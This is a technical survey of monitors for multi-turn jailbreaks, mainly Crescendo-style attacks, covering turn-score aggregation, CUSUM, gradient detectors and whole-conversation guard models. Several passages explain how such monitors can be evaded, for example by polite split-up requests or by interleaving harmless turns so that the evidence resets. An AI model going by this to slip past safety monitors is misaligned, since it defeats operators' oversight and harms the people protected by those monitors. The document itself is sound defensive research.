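| Turns kept | AUROC, path features with logistic regression | AUROC, path features with gradient boosting | AUROC, Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.697 | 0.682 | 0.575 |
| 5 | 0.668 | 0.659 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.622 | 0.494 |
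| 3 | 0.630 | 0.651 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.609 | 0.586 | 0.488 |

With about 130 successes in the test portion, the AUROC of 0.609 from two turns has a margin of error of roughly 0.06 either way, so the classifier probably does better than guessing, but not by much. For logistic regression, the advantage over guessing falls from 0.197 with six turns to 0.109 with two, so almost half of it depends on later turns, although Ozmen and Majumdar describe the signal as front-loaded. The six-turn result also includes some successes that ended at turn 6, where the last reply already contains the harmful content, so only the results for five turns or fewer measure advance warning alone.

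Every conversation in the test was an attack, so a perfect detector of harmful intent would give them all the same high score and have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Llama Guard's AUROC of 0.494 on four turns therefore doesn't show that it missed the attacks. Its reported precision and recall are more informative, because they imply that it flagged about 6% of the attempts from their first two turns and 12% from six. Llama Guard looks for harmful content, and it classified most of these openings as harmless. The test included no ordinary conversations, so it can't show whether 6% is more than Llama Guard would flag among honest users.

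### Success is not the same as intent

The path classifiers have the same limitation. They learned to separate successful attacks from failed ones, and their data included no harmless conversations. An AUROC of 0.61 from two turns means that, if the user is attacking, the opening weakly predicts whether the attack will succeed. It does not show that anyone can detect the user's intent that early.

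Even the prediction of success may depend on recognizing the target model. Ozmen and Majumdar pooled conversations with four targets that differed widely in how often attacks succeeded, and the features included the path of the model's replies. A classifier could do better than guessing by recognizing the style of gpt-oss-120b, where attacks succeeded least often, without any information about the attack. Separate results for each target would show how well the classifier predicts success without this cue.

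Keeping only conversations of six or more turns also removed most of the successful attacks, leaving about 640 of some 5,240 (12%), but kept nearly all the failures. The two-turn result therefore describes the openings of attacks that took at least six turns to work. It leaves out the quicker successes, which were far more common and gave a monitor the least time to react.

A fairer test would take every attempt still running after turn 2 and predict which ones succeed later. All the conversations would then be the same length when the prediction is made, and attacks that succeeded at turn 3 would still be in the data. Statisticians call this landmark analysis and use it in survival studies. The test would also need other kinds of attack, since all of these were Crescendo attempts by one attacker model. An attacker who splits a goal into parts, or repeats a request after each refusal, may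 produce a very different path.

### An error bound that is too loose to help

Ozmen and Majumdar offer a mathematical reason why a short opening should be enough. They consider a feature whose average differs by Δ between the two groups and whose spread within each group is σ, with the threshold halfway between the averages. The classifier makes an error only when a conversation lies at least Δ/2 from its group's average, toward the other group's average. If the tails of the distribution are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the chance of an error is at most exp(−(Δ/2)²/2σ²), which equals exp(−Δ²/8σ²).

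The paper uses this bound to find the separation that guarantees an error of at most ε. The correct condition is Δ ≥ σ√(8 log(1/ε)), but the paper prints log(ε) in place of log(1/ε). Since log(ε) is negative for ε below 1, the printed version has a negative number under the square root. This is only a slip, and the bound itself is correct.

The larger problem is that the measured separation is too small for the bound to be useful. At Δ = 0.74σ, the bound only limits the error to 93%, while a coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time. The actual error would be about 36% if both groups were normally distributed and equally common. The bound falls below 50% only when Δ exceeds about 2.35σ, and below 5% at about 4.9σ. For the first two turns, the AUROC of 0.609 corresponds to a separation of only 0.39σ and a bound of 98%. Both separations are for all the features together, but the bound applies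 to a single feature, which would probably do worse. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect short openings to suffice, and the case for them depends entirely on the measured AUROCs.

### A signal from single messages, tested on dialogue

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* compares attacks with harmless conversations. It applies GradSafe, a detector that other researchers built for single messages, to dialogue. GradSafe adds the agreeing reply "Sure" to the user's message and computes the gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. Harmful messages produce similar gradients. The detector's score is the cosine similarity between the new message's gradient and the average gradient for known harmful messages, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The operator needs access to the model's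 parameters but can score a message before the model replies.

The team slid a window over the user's messages, scored each window and used the highest score for the conversation. The window held either a single message or a message and those just before it. The team also tried scoring all the user's messages as a single text. They never gave the detector the model's replies.

The attacks were the 537 human-written jailbreaks in Scale's collection, described earlier. The team compared them mainly with 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, sampled to match the attacks in length. A second comparison set had 183 conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote on everyday topics such as cooking and travel. The team also ran Crescendo on 200 harmful goals, with 149 confirmed successes.

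| Attacks | Harmless conversations | Model supplying the gradients | AUROC, one message | AUROC, three messages | AUROC, all messages joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Written by Gemini | Llama 3.1 8B | – | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| Human-written | Real | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.810 | 0.761 | 0.738 |
| Successful Crescendo | Real | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.502 | 0.305 | 0.316 |
| Human-written | Real | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.561 | 0.573 | 0.591 |

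The results depended heavily on which harmless conversations were used. With a window of three messages, the AUROC fell from 0.98 against the invented conversations to 0.76 against the real ones. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the invented conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. The invented conversations were cleaner in content, but most were also only two turns long, so part of the gap is another effect of length. Some of the real conversations contained jailbreak templates, which the team found in a manual check and chose to keep. A few of the false positives may therefore have been correct alarms, but hardly enough to explain a rate of 90%.

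On Llama, adding earlier messages made detection worse. At a false-positive rate of 10%, scoring single messages caught 51% of the human-written attacks, and scoring all the messages together caught 32%. The paper attributes this to dilution, meaning that harmless text pulls the gradient away from the harmful direction. If that is right, the signal comes from one or a few messages close to the harmful request, and earlier messages mostly add noise. But on Qwen, scoring all the messages together worked best, though no setting did much better than guessing on that model. The dilution explanation may apply only to some models.

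*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* found the opposite of dilution with a different detector.

The 2026 paper scored each user message alone and then with the user's earlier messages. Including the earlier messages cut the false-positive rate from 51% to 22% and the share of missed attacks from 6.3% to 4.2%. These percentages would fit a test with only 82 harmless conversations, so they are imprecise. The data appear to come from a collection that Hu and colleagues also used. They describe it as attacks in which the user defines a code and then writes in it. A coded message makes sense only alongside the turn that defined the code, so earlier turns should help more in these attacks than in most conversations.

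The Crescendo results in the gradient study are the most relevant to early warning. The detector could not tell a successful attack from a real harmless conversation by the user's most suspicious message, even when that message could come from any turn. The same detector seems unlikely to do better with the opening messages alone. In these attacks the user's messages stayed neutral and formal, and the harmful content appeared in the model's replies, which the detector did not read.

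Conversation length may explain part of the AUROCs below 0.5. The successful Crescendo attacks had 3.1 user messages on average, while the harmless conversations matched the longer human-written attacks in length. A longer conversation has more chances to produce one high score. If every message's score were an independent draw from the same distribution, a three-message attack would outscore a seven-message harmless conversation only 30% of the time. Length cannot explain why the AUROC dropped from 0.50 to 0.31 with wider windows, because the number of windows stayed the same.

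### Alarms before the model complies

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing early detection against harmless conversations. Its detector reads the internal activity of the target model, Qwen2.5-7B, before each reply and accumulates a risk score over the turns. In borderline cases, it simulates three more turns, once with typical attack messages and once with typical harmless ones, and raises an alarm if the two simulations differ enough.

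The team measured the detector's lead, the number of turns from its first alarm to the model's first harmful reply. A reply counted as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers labeled it harmful. An alarm with a lead of zero is still in time, because the detector runs before the model replies. On three collections of attacks, the average lead was between 1.06 and 1.20 turns, with false-positive rates of 6.6% to 8.0%. Without the simulated futures, the average lead on the largest collection fell from 1.11 turns to 0.53.

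Five guard models that checked each turn separately had negative average leads, so their alarms came too late on average. At least one of them, WildGuard, was set to check the AI model's replies, so it could hardly have raised a correct alarm before the AI model gave a harmful reply.

The lead depends heavily on how compliance is defined. On the largest collection, the average alarm came 1.54 turns before the first harmful reply when all three classifiers had to agree that a reply was harmful, 1.11 turns before it when two had to agree, and 1.53 turns after it when one was enough. The last definition may place the harm too early, because a single classifier can flag a harmless reply by mistake. Still, the first flagged reply can't come before turn 1, so the alarms came at turn 2.5 or later on average, in attacks of about five turns. Most of them were therefore probably not based on the opening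 one or two turns alone. Yan and colleagues report no separate score for those turns.

The harmless conversations were probably easier to classify than real ones. GPT-4o wrote them on the same topics as the attacks and with a similar number of turns. The team then replaced any conversation in which one of the three classifiers flagged a turn. Real users sometimes write things that such classifiers flag, and the gradient study showed how much worse a detector can perform on real conversations.

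A detector could also have learned to recognize GPT-4o's style. Yan and colleagues have some evidence against this. A difference in style should show in single turns, but a version of their detector that processed each turn separately had an AUROC of only 0.517. Shuffling the turns reduced the full detector's AUROC from 0.908 to 0.633, so their order mattered. However, when Yan and colleagues removed the part that connects the turns, which they say reduces the system to single-turn classification, it still caught 83% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 9.8%. That implies an AUROC of at least about 0.75, far above 0.517. The two single-turn tests may have differed in other ways, but together they leave it unclear how much the detector relied on how the conversation developed.

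### What a correct answer would be at turn 2

Ozmen and Majumdar judge an opening by what happened later, as do Yan and colleagues, so two innocent questions count as part of an attack if the user went on to ask for something harmful. *TRACE* instead uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to relabel the conversation at each user message, on a five-level scale. A sensitive but harmless request gets level 2, and the defence answers normally. A conversation heading in a harmful direction gets level 3, and the defence answers cautiously. A disguised request for harmful content gets level 4, and the defence declines.

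Labeling each turn separately suits an operator who has to decide what to do with the current message, because a monitor that lets an innocent opening pass is then counted as correct. But such labels cannot show how early a monitor could identify an attacker, because they may count the attacker's first questions as harmless. To measure that, researchers need to label each opening by whether the conversation later became harmful, and compare the openings of harmful conversations with those of real harmless ones on the same topics, cut at the same turn.

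A result clearly above chance might still be too weak to act on. Suppose a monitor could separate attacks from harmless conversations after two turns with an AUROC of 0.61, the figure Ozmen and Majumdar obtained for separating success from failure. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, the monitor would catch about 19% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 10%, and fewer than 3% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Operators could not reasonably block users on that basis, though they might use the score to choose which conversations to watch more closely.

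In some attacks, the opening turns contain no evidence of harmful intent, so a monitor that raised an alarm at turn 2 would be right only by luck. The training data of Hu and colleagues include 903 conversations with a single harmful message late in an otherwise harmless exchange, and 253 in which the last request turns a harmless discussion into harmful content.

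## Adding up weak evidence from turn to turn

A monitor that can barely distinguish an attack from an ordinary conversation after two turns can delay its decision and add evidence from each later turn to what it already has. How much this helps depends on how much evidence each turn contributes and how much the turns repeat one another.

Suppose a monitor scores every turn, and the scores are normally distributed, with an average half a standard deviation higher in attacks than in harmless conversations. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the operator has to set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average, which only 3% of attack turns exceed. If the operator adds the scores of *n* turns, the gap between the averages grows by a factor of *n* but the random spread grows only by a factor of √*n*, so the separation becomes 0.5√*n* standard deviations. At the same false-positive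 rate, the operator then catches 9% of attacks with four turns (a separation of 1) and 37% with sixteen (a separation of 2).

These figures assume that the turns are independent, but often they won't be. A toxicology student may ask sixteen questions that all score high because of their subject. If any two turns in a conversation have a correlation of ρ, then *n* turns count as only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, sixteen turns count as four, and recall drops from 37% back to 9%. Even an endless conversation would count as only 1/ρ, or five, independent turns, which gives a recall of about 11%. The 0.2 is invented, and an operator would have to measure the correlation on its own traffic.

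Many monitors judge each turn separately and raise an alarm at the first one over the threshold. With a false-positive rate of 1% per turn, a harmless conversation of twenty turns has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of at least one false flag if errors are independent across turns. Correlation lowers this figure because the false flags cluster in the same conversations. To keep the rate at 1% for a whole conversation of sixteen turns, the operator would have to cut the rate per turn to about 0.06%. Judging each turn separately would then catch 5% of the sixteen-turn attacks in the example, compared with 37% for the sum.

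### Four ways to combine turn scores

An operator can combine turn scores into a conversation score by taking the highest, the average, the sum, or a fading sum, in which older scores count less. In the invented conversations below, an ordinary turn scores 0.1 and a weakly suspicious one scores 0.4. At each turn, the fading sum keeps 80% of its previous value and adds the new score.

| Conversation | Highest | Average | Sum | Fading sum |
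|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: 7 ordinary turns, then one scoring 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 1.22 |
| Attack: 8 weakly suspicious turns | 0.4 | 0.40 | 3.2 | 1.66 |
| Attack: 32 ordinary turns, then 8 weakly suspicious | 0.4 | 0.16 | 6.4 | 1.75 |
| Attack: 40 turns, every tenth weakly suspicious | 0.4 | 0.13 | 5.2 | 0.84 |
| Harmless: 1 ordinary turn, then 1 weakly suspicious | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
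| Harmless: 39 ordinary turns, then 1 weakly suspicious | 0.4 | 0.11 | 4.3 | 0.80 |

Of the four attacks, the highest score detects only the one with a single glaring turn, because the other three have the same highest score as the harmless conversations. It is still the best choice for attacks that are obvious in only one turn. If one turn of a sixteen-turn conversation stands four standard deviations above the harmless average and the rest look ordinary, the highest score catches about 78% of such attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the sum catches 9%.

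The average is higher for the short harmless conversation than for three of the four attacks. Averaging also has a limit, which Corll (2026) proves in *Peak + Accumulation*. If every turn scores *s*, any weighted average of the turns is *s*, however many turns there are. Persistent attacks therefore never reach a threshold above their turn scores. Corll tested this on nine handwritten attacks with a threshold of 0.7. Five matched a suspicious pattern on every user turn and still scored between 0.3 and 0.5.

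A persistent attack scores higher on Corll's weighted average than one suspicious turn in an otherwise clean conversation, although he says the two score the same. With his weights, which rise from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the last, four turns at 0.5 average 0.5, while three turns at 0 followed by one at 0.5 average 0.17. The main problem with the average is that its threshold is fixed. Chance variation in an average shrinks as the conversation gets longer, so an operator could lower the threshold with each turn and recover the lost evidence.

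A plain sum has the opposite fault. Ordinary turns score a little above zero, so every conversation crosses a fixed threshold if it goes on long enough. The harmless 40-turn conversation already has a higher sum than two of the attacks. Subtracting the usual score of a harmless turn from each turn's score removes most of this growth, but chance variation still builds up as the conversation gets longer.

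The fading sum does best in the table, but it barely separates the slowest attack (0.84) from a long harmless conversation with one odd turn (0.80). After ten turns, only 11% of a suspicious score is left. The sum also levels off, so eight turns at 0.4 bring it to 1.66, but more turns at 0.4 would never bring it to 2. *Change Detection Algorithms*, a textbook chapter on monitoring machines and signals, describes this method and a close relative, the moving window, which counts only the most recent scores. The window also loses old evidence, and more abruptly, because a score that leaves it stops counting altogether.

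Corll's own solution combines several of these ideas. It is for software that sits between an application and the model and has to decide in microseconds, without running another model. The software matches each user message against lists of suspicious phrases. The conversation score is the highest turn score, plus 0.45 times the share of turns with a match, plus 0.15 for each category of phrase beyond the first. Rising scores and nearly repeated messages add bonuses. Four turns at 0.5 now score 0.95, above the threshold of 0.7.

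The formula caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.2%). The false-positive rate is fairly convincing because nearly all the harmless conversations were real, but the detection rate is not, because Corll assembled almost all the attacks from sentences he had sorted into the categories his patterns are designed to detect. He also tried two collections of attacks in innocuous language, one of them in the style of Crescendo. The formula caught none of these, because the scores for individual turns contained no evidence to add up. Corll treats these attacks as out of scope, but they are the gradual attacks for which an operator would most want to add up evidence.

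Two details of the study are reasons for more caution. First, Corll says the final figures come from conversations he never used for tuning, but the plot of his tuning runs shows the same numbers of attacks and harmless conversations, so the two sets may overlap or be identical. Second, recall rose from 77.4% to 89.8% when he raised the weight on persistence from 0.375 to 0.4, because a group of attacks that scored 0.3 on every turn all reached the 0.7 threshold at once. Real attacks would be less uniform, and those with even a few harmless turns would score lower. An attack with turn scores of 0.3 needs a match in at least 89% of its turns to reach the threshold.

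The bonus for near-repetition is 0.7, which is enough to reach the threshold without any suspicious phrase. The system therefore blocks a user who sends nearly the same long message four times in a row, whatever the message is about.

### From Wald's test to CUSUM

Weights such as 0.45 and 0.15 come from trial and error. Statisticians weight a score in a more principled way, by converting it into a log-likelihood ratio, ℓ = ln(*p*₁(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*)), where *p*₁(*x*) is the probability of the score *x* in an attack and *p*₀(*x*) is its probability in a harmless conversation. The ratio is positive if the score is more likely in an attack and negative if it is more likely in a harmless conversation. If the turns are independent, their probabilities multiply, so their log-likelihood ratios add, and the sum measures the evidence from all the turns together.

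Take a simple monitor that labels each turn suspicious or harmless. It labels 54% of turns in attacks as suspicious and 24% of turns in harmless conversations. A suspicious label is about 2.2 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless conversation, and the natural logarithm of 2.2 is +0.8. A harmless label is about 0.6 times as likely in an attack (46% against 76%), and the logarithm of 0.6 is −0.5.

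In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald used such sums to decide between two hypotheses. His test adds up the values of ℓ until the sum reaches an upper threshold, where it accepts one hypothesis, or a lower threshold, where it accepts the other. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries*, a survey of the field, that among all tests with error rates at least as low, Wald's needs the fewest observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution.

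Wald's test fits conversations poorly because it stops for good once it decides "harmless". A user can ask ten honest questions and start an attack with the eleventh. In 1954 E. S. Page, who worked on quality control in factories, proposed starting the test again every time it ended in a verdict of "no change", and putting the lower threshold at zero. The result is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

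*G*ᵢ = max(0, *G*ᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ), with *G*₀ = 0, and an alarm as soon as *G*ᵢ ≥ *h*.

The reset to zero prevents a long harmless opening from hiding an attack. After twenty harmless turns at −0.5 each, a plain sum of log-likelihood ratios would be −10 and would take 15 suspicious turns in a row to reach 2. CUSUM is at 0 after the same opening and reaches 2 in three suspicious turns.

*Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026), a physics paper that uses the same rule, derives it by comparing "no change" with a change at every possible point. An alarm at threshold *h* means that, for at least one of those points, the observations are at least *e*ʰ times as likely if a change began there as if there was no change. With *h* = 2, that is about 7.4 times.

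With values of +0.8 and −0.5 and a threshold of 2, the same kind of evidence can trigger an alarm early or late.

| Turn | All turns suspicious: ℓ | *G* | Suspicious and harmless turns alternate: ℓ | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | 0.8 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | +0.8 | 1.6 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | +0.8 | 2.4 (alarm) | +0.8 | 1.1 |
| 4 | | | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | | | +0.8 | 1.4 |
| 6 | | | −0.5 | 0.9 |
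| 7 | | | +0.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 | | | −0.5 | 1.2 |
| 9 | | | +0.8 | 2.0 (alarm) |

Consecutive suspicious turns set off the alarm at turn 3. If they alternate with harmless ones, the alarm doesn't go off until turn 9, after five suspicious turns, and many attacks would be over by then.

With the monitor above and independent turns, CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raises an alarm about 8 turns after an attack begins, on average, and raises a false alarm about once in every 54 turns of harmless conversation. That is far too often for a service where misuse is rare. Raising the threshold to 4 would reduce false alarms to roughly one in 500 turns, but the average delay would grow to about 18 turns. Multi-turn attacks in the studies described so far typically lasted between three and eight turns, so even a very good rule for adding up the labels is too slow when the monitor labels turns this poorly.

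CUSUM has a strong claim to be the best rule of its kind. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, showed that simple rules can be asymptotically optimal for this problem. For CUSUM, this means that as false alarms become very rare, no other rule with equally rare false alarms has a clearly shorter worst-case delay. Later work proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal. Both results concern a long stream of observations, such as the output of a factory, with no deadline for the alarm. A conversation may end after four turns, and the theorems don't guarantee an alarm by then.

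### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee requires the evidence to rise on average once an attack begins and to fall on average in harmless conversation. *Change Detection Algorithms* shows that true log-likelihood ratios meet this condition whenever the two distributions differ. In the example, the evidence rises by an average of about 0.2 per turn in attacks and falls by an average of 0.18 per turn in harmless conversations.

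The operator, however, has to estimate the two distributions from past conversations, and the next attacker may behave differently. With values of +0.8 and −0.5, the average is positive only if more than 38% of turns receive the suspicious label. If an attack keeps repeating one suspicious turn followed by two harmless ones, *G* goes from 0.8 to 0.3 to 0 each time, and the alarm never sounds. If half of an honest user's questions look suspicious, as with the toxicology student, *G* tends to rise just as it would in an attack and eventually sets off a false alarm.

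Numerical scores behave in the same way. When scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and their averages differ by δ, the log-likelihood ratio is δ(*x* − δ/2), where *x* is the score measured from the harmless average. Subtracting δ/2 makes the evidence fall in harmless conversations, but also in any attack that raises scores by less than half of what the operator assumed.

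A poorly set baseline can also break the condition for harmless conversations. If the evidence averages exactly zero in normal conditions, *G* drifts up and down by chance, and the reset at zero stops the downward moves from cancelling the upward ones. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a study of radio signals, points out that the sum can then cross a positive threshold even though nothing has changed. It corrects for this by subtracting an offset halfway between the averages before and after the change.

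The detector by Yan and colleagues, described in the previous section, seems to have this fault. It turns each risk score into log-odds and subtracts the average log-odds of harmless conversations before adding the result to *G*. The evidence from harmless conversations therefore averages about zero, when it should be negative. The team measured a false alarm rate of 7.9% in test conversations of about five turns, which give *G* little time to drift. The rate would probably be much higher in harmless conversations of fifty turns.

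The turn scores in that detector also overlap, because each is computed from the whole conversation up to that turn. A suspicious message at turn 2 can raise the scores for turns 2 through 5, so CUSUM may count it four times. This may work in practice, but the theorems that assume independent observations no longer apply.

Yan and colleagues removed CUSUM to test what it contributed. The false-positive rate rose from 7.9% to 13.8%, and they conclude that CUSUM is essential for suppressing false alarms. But recall also rose, from 88.7% to 93.8%, and the average alarm came 1.49 turns before the first harmful reply instead of 1.11. Lowering the detector's threshold would change all three figures in the same direction. If the scores are roughly normal with equal spread, the results imply that attacks and harmless conversations are 2.62 standard deviations apart with CUSUM and 2.63 without it.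 By this measure, CUSUM made the detector raise fewer alarms without making it better at telling the two groups apart. A fair test would adjust both versions to the same false-positive rate, then compare their recall and how early they raise the alarm.

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies CUSUM within a single prompt, tracking a model's uncertainty about each next token to detect machine-made attack text at the end. CUSUM suits this task because such text raises the uncertainty over a long stretch, while ordinary prompts have only brief spikes. In the main tests, the team subtracted no offset from the standardized scores. They got better results on all six models by adding 0.5 at each token, which they acknowledge falls outside the classical rule. If ordinary text averages about zero on this scale, adding 0.5 makes the sum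 rise on every prompt, so longer prompts score higher whether or not they contain an attack. Part of the improvement could therefore come from prompt length, just as length inflated the near-perfect score for conversation paths.

### A CUSUM monitor that missed most attacks

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) ran the most direct test of CUSUM on multi-turn attacks in *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit of six defences. They took a published framework in which a monitor checks the conversation after every turn and can halt it. The framework doesn't specify how to combine evidence across turns, so they added CUSUM. They ran 1,000 attacks, each split across four turns, on each of six openly available models. The guard model Llama Guard 3 classified each attack as successful or not, and three people checked a sample of its labels.

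| Outcome by the judge | Conversations | With an alarm | Share with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 2,526 | 306 | 12.1% |
| Other | 3,474 | 523 | 15.1% |

The monitor raised no alarm in 2,220 of the 2,526 successful attacks, and alarms were slightly more common in the other conversations. Pratap and colleagues conclude that CUSUM's condition failed because each turn of a split-up attack looks polite and harmless, so the evidence never builds up. They had predicted this pattern before looking at the results.

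That explanation is plausible, but the audit doesn't test it directly. It reports no scores for individual turns, which would show whether the evidence rose during attacks. The 3,474 "clean" conversations also appear to be attacks that failed, so the 15.1% is not a false-positive rate in the usual sense. Like the study of conversation paths, the audit compares successful attacks with failed ones, and an alarm in either group is correct if the monitor is meant to detect harmful intent.

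Failed attacks may even have looked more suspicious than successful ones, because a monitor is more likely to flag an openly harmful message and the model is more likely to refuse it. Differences between the six models don't explain the gap. If alarms had been unrelated to success within each model, the monitor would have flagged about 362 of the successful attacks, but it flagged only 306.

Another possible reason is that the monitor stopped some attacks. The rule as described halts a conversation at the first alarm. If the test software did this, an attack halted in time would count as unsuccessful, and the alarm would appear among the 523 errors. Pratap and colleagues don't say whether flagged conversations continued, and they ran no multi-turn attacks without the monitor for comparison. In the case most favourable to the monitor, all 523 attacks would have succeeded without it. It would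 then have flagged 829 of 3,049 dangerous attacks, or 27%, which is more than double the published figure but still poor.

The scorer is the hardest part of the audit to judge because the published figures combine two scorers. A list of keywords scored the turns in half of the conversations, and a language model scored them in the other half. A keyword scorer will almost certainly miss attacks in polite language, however its scores are added up, so the combined figure could hide a much better result for the language model. If each scorer was given half of the successful attacks, the language model caught at most about 24% of its half, and that assumes the keyword scorer caught none.

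The alarm rates for the six models also cast doubt on the scores. They range from 0.6% of conversations with OLMo 3.1 to 26.8% with Gemma 4. As formally described, the monitor reads only the user's prompts, so it would have raised about the same number of alarms for each model if all six had received the same attacks. Either the attacks differed, the monitor also read the replies, or the scorer worked differently from model to model.

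The threshold matters as much as the scorer. Pratap and colleagues set it to produce a fixed rate of false alarms, but they report neither the rate nor the threshold. If they allowed false alarms in 1% of harmless conversations, alarms in 13.8% of all attacks would mean the turn scores carried some information. Four independent turns would give about that result if each separated attacks from harmless conversations by 0.6 standard deviations. But if they allowed false alarms in 14%, the scores carried none. A high threshold could also make an alarm impossible within four turns. For example, if the CUSUM total can rise by at most 0.8 per turn, it cannot reach a threshold of 4 before the fifth turn.

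The audit is therefore good evidence that this monitor, as built and tuned, would have missed most of these attacks, but weak evidence against CUSUM itself, because any rule for adding up turn scores would have performed poorly with the same scores over four turns. The audit compares its result with the 93% success rate that the developers of the original framework reported on a different collection of split-up attacks. Pratap and colleagues attribute the gap to the individual steps in that collection looking more suspicious, but the scorer and the way of combining evidence may also have differed. They say the most important follow-up is to report results separately for the two scorers, and the records they released contain the labels needed to calculate those results.

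## Monitors that read the whole conversation

Adding up turn scores cannot reveal harm that no single message shows. A monitor that reads the messages together sometimes can.

Suppose one user says they run a shop, another says they work for a bank, and each asks for a notice to send to customers. If each wants a notice from their own business, both requests are ordinary. If the shop owner wants a notice from the bank, or the bank employee wants one from the shop, the request may be fraud. If all four combinations are equally common, each message appears as often in ordinary conversations as in suspicious ones, so its log-likelihood ratio is 0, and so is the sum over each conversation. A monitor that compares the two messages in a conversation can still separate the ordinary conversations from the suspicious ones perfectly.

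A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each of *n* turns processes 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 turns of text. For a twenty-turn conversation, that is 210 turns, compared with 20 if it read each turn only once. An operator can avoid much of this repeated processing by storing the model's intermediate results for text that has not changed.

### A general model with the transcript

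In the simplest design, the operator gives a general-purpose language model the transcript so far after every message and asks whether the conversation is heading toward harm. The model returns a label or a score. The operator doesn't have to train anything but pays to run a large model each time.

Hu and colleagues compared their own detector, described below, with several general models. The last column of the table converts recall and false-positive rate into the number of standard deviations between the average scores of harmful and harmless conversations, assuming both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread.

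| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four messages only | 36.2% | 3.4% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, three questions about the whole conversation, two must agree | 37.0% | 3.2% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, same three questions, one is enough | 47.1% | 5.8% | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.1% | 3.8% | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% | 2.4 |
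| Detector by Hu and colleagues | 92.1% | 2.8% | 3.3 |

Llama separated the two groups no better when it read the whole conversation than when it read only the last four messages, even though it answered three separate questions about the user's aim, the possible harm and known attack patterns. The newer Claude models did better, so a model's ability seems to matter more than the amount of text it reads.

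In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found something similar with guard models. They measured F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged conversations that are attacks. F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Model | F1, whole conversation | F1, last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
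| GPT-5 Nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

None of the four did better with the whole conversation. Albrethsen and colleagues attribute this to dilution, as the gradient study did for its own results. At least half of their harmless conversations fit into five turns, so the difference probably comes mainly from the longer attacks. A model can receive the whole conversation and still fail to connect a message with one from ten turns earlier. The designs below divide the work or train a system specifically for it.

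### Separate checks for the message, the history and the reply

*THRD* uses three prompted checks and a formula to judge a conversation. The turn assessor gives the current message a risk score *R* from 1 to 5. The history analyser looks for role-play setups, increasingly sensitive topics and steps that together lead toward a harmful goal, and labels the conversation safe or unsafe. The response evaluator judges whether a reply may help the user do harm later. It runs only in some cases, such as when the current message has a medium risk score.

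The formula for turn *i* is

*F*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ + (1 − (*R*ᵢ − 1)/4) × √(α*H*ᵢ₋₁² + β*A*ᵢ₋₁²).

*H* is the history verdict and *A* is the verdict on the reply. Each equals a constant γ if the verdict is bad and 0 otherwise, and α and β are weights. The bracketed term reduces the influence of the past as the current message gets more dangerous, from full weight at *R* = 1 to none at *R* = 5. If *F* has not fallen over the last three turns, the defence adds a further penalty δ.

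The model answers normally if the score is at most 2, and under safety instructions if it is between 2 and 3.5. Above 3.5, the defence refuses. After one refusal, it refuses every later message in that conversation without checking it.

Suppose α and β are 1 and γ is 1.6 (invented values), and leave out the penalty.

| Risk of current message | No bad verdict | One bad verdict | Two bad verdicts |
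|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0, answer | 2.6, caution | 3.3, caution |
| 2 | 2.0, answer | 3.2, caution | 3.7, refuse |
| 3 | 3.0, caution | 3.8, refuse | 4.1, refuse |
| 4 | 4.0, refuse | 4.4, refuse | 4.6, refuse |
| 5 | 5.0, refuse | 5.0, refuse | 5.0, refuse |

Both verdicts in the formula come from the previous turn. In the example of the shop and the bank, the defence would judge the request for a notice by itself and compare it with the user's stated job only in time for the next message. The delay is most harmful at this point because the message that completes a split goal is the one that should be compared with the others.

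On one consumer graphics card, the checks took about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen2.5-7B and 22 seconds with Llama 3 8B, mostly because of the history analyser. Since its verdict is needed only at the next turn, an operator could save waiting time by running it while the user reads the reply. The user would then wait about three or four seconds for the turn assessor, which is still long for a chat service.

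The team tested the defence on these two small models against two kinds of attack software. X-Teaming uses several cooperating AI agents to plan an attack, and Tempest explores many branches of a conversation. Without a defence, 73% to 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model, the software and the set of harmful goals. With the defence, 0.2% to 4.0% succeeded.

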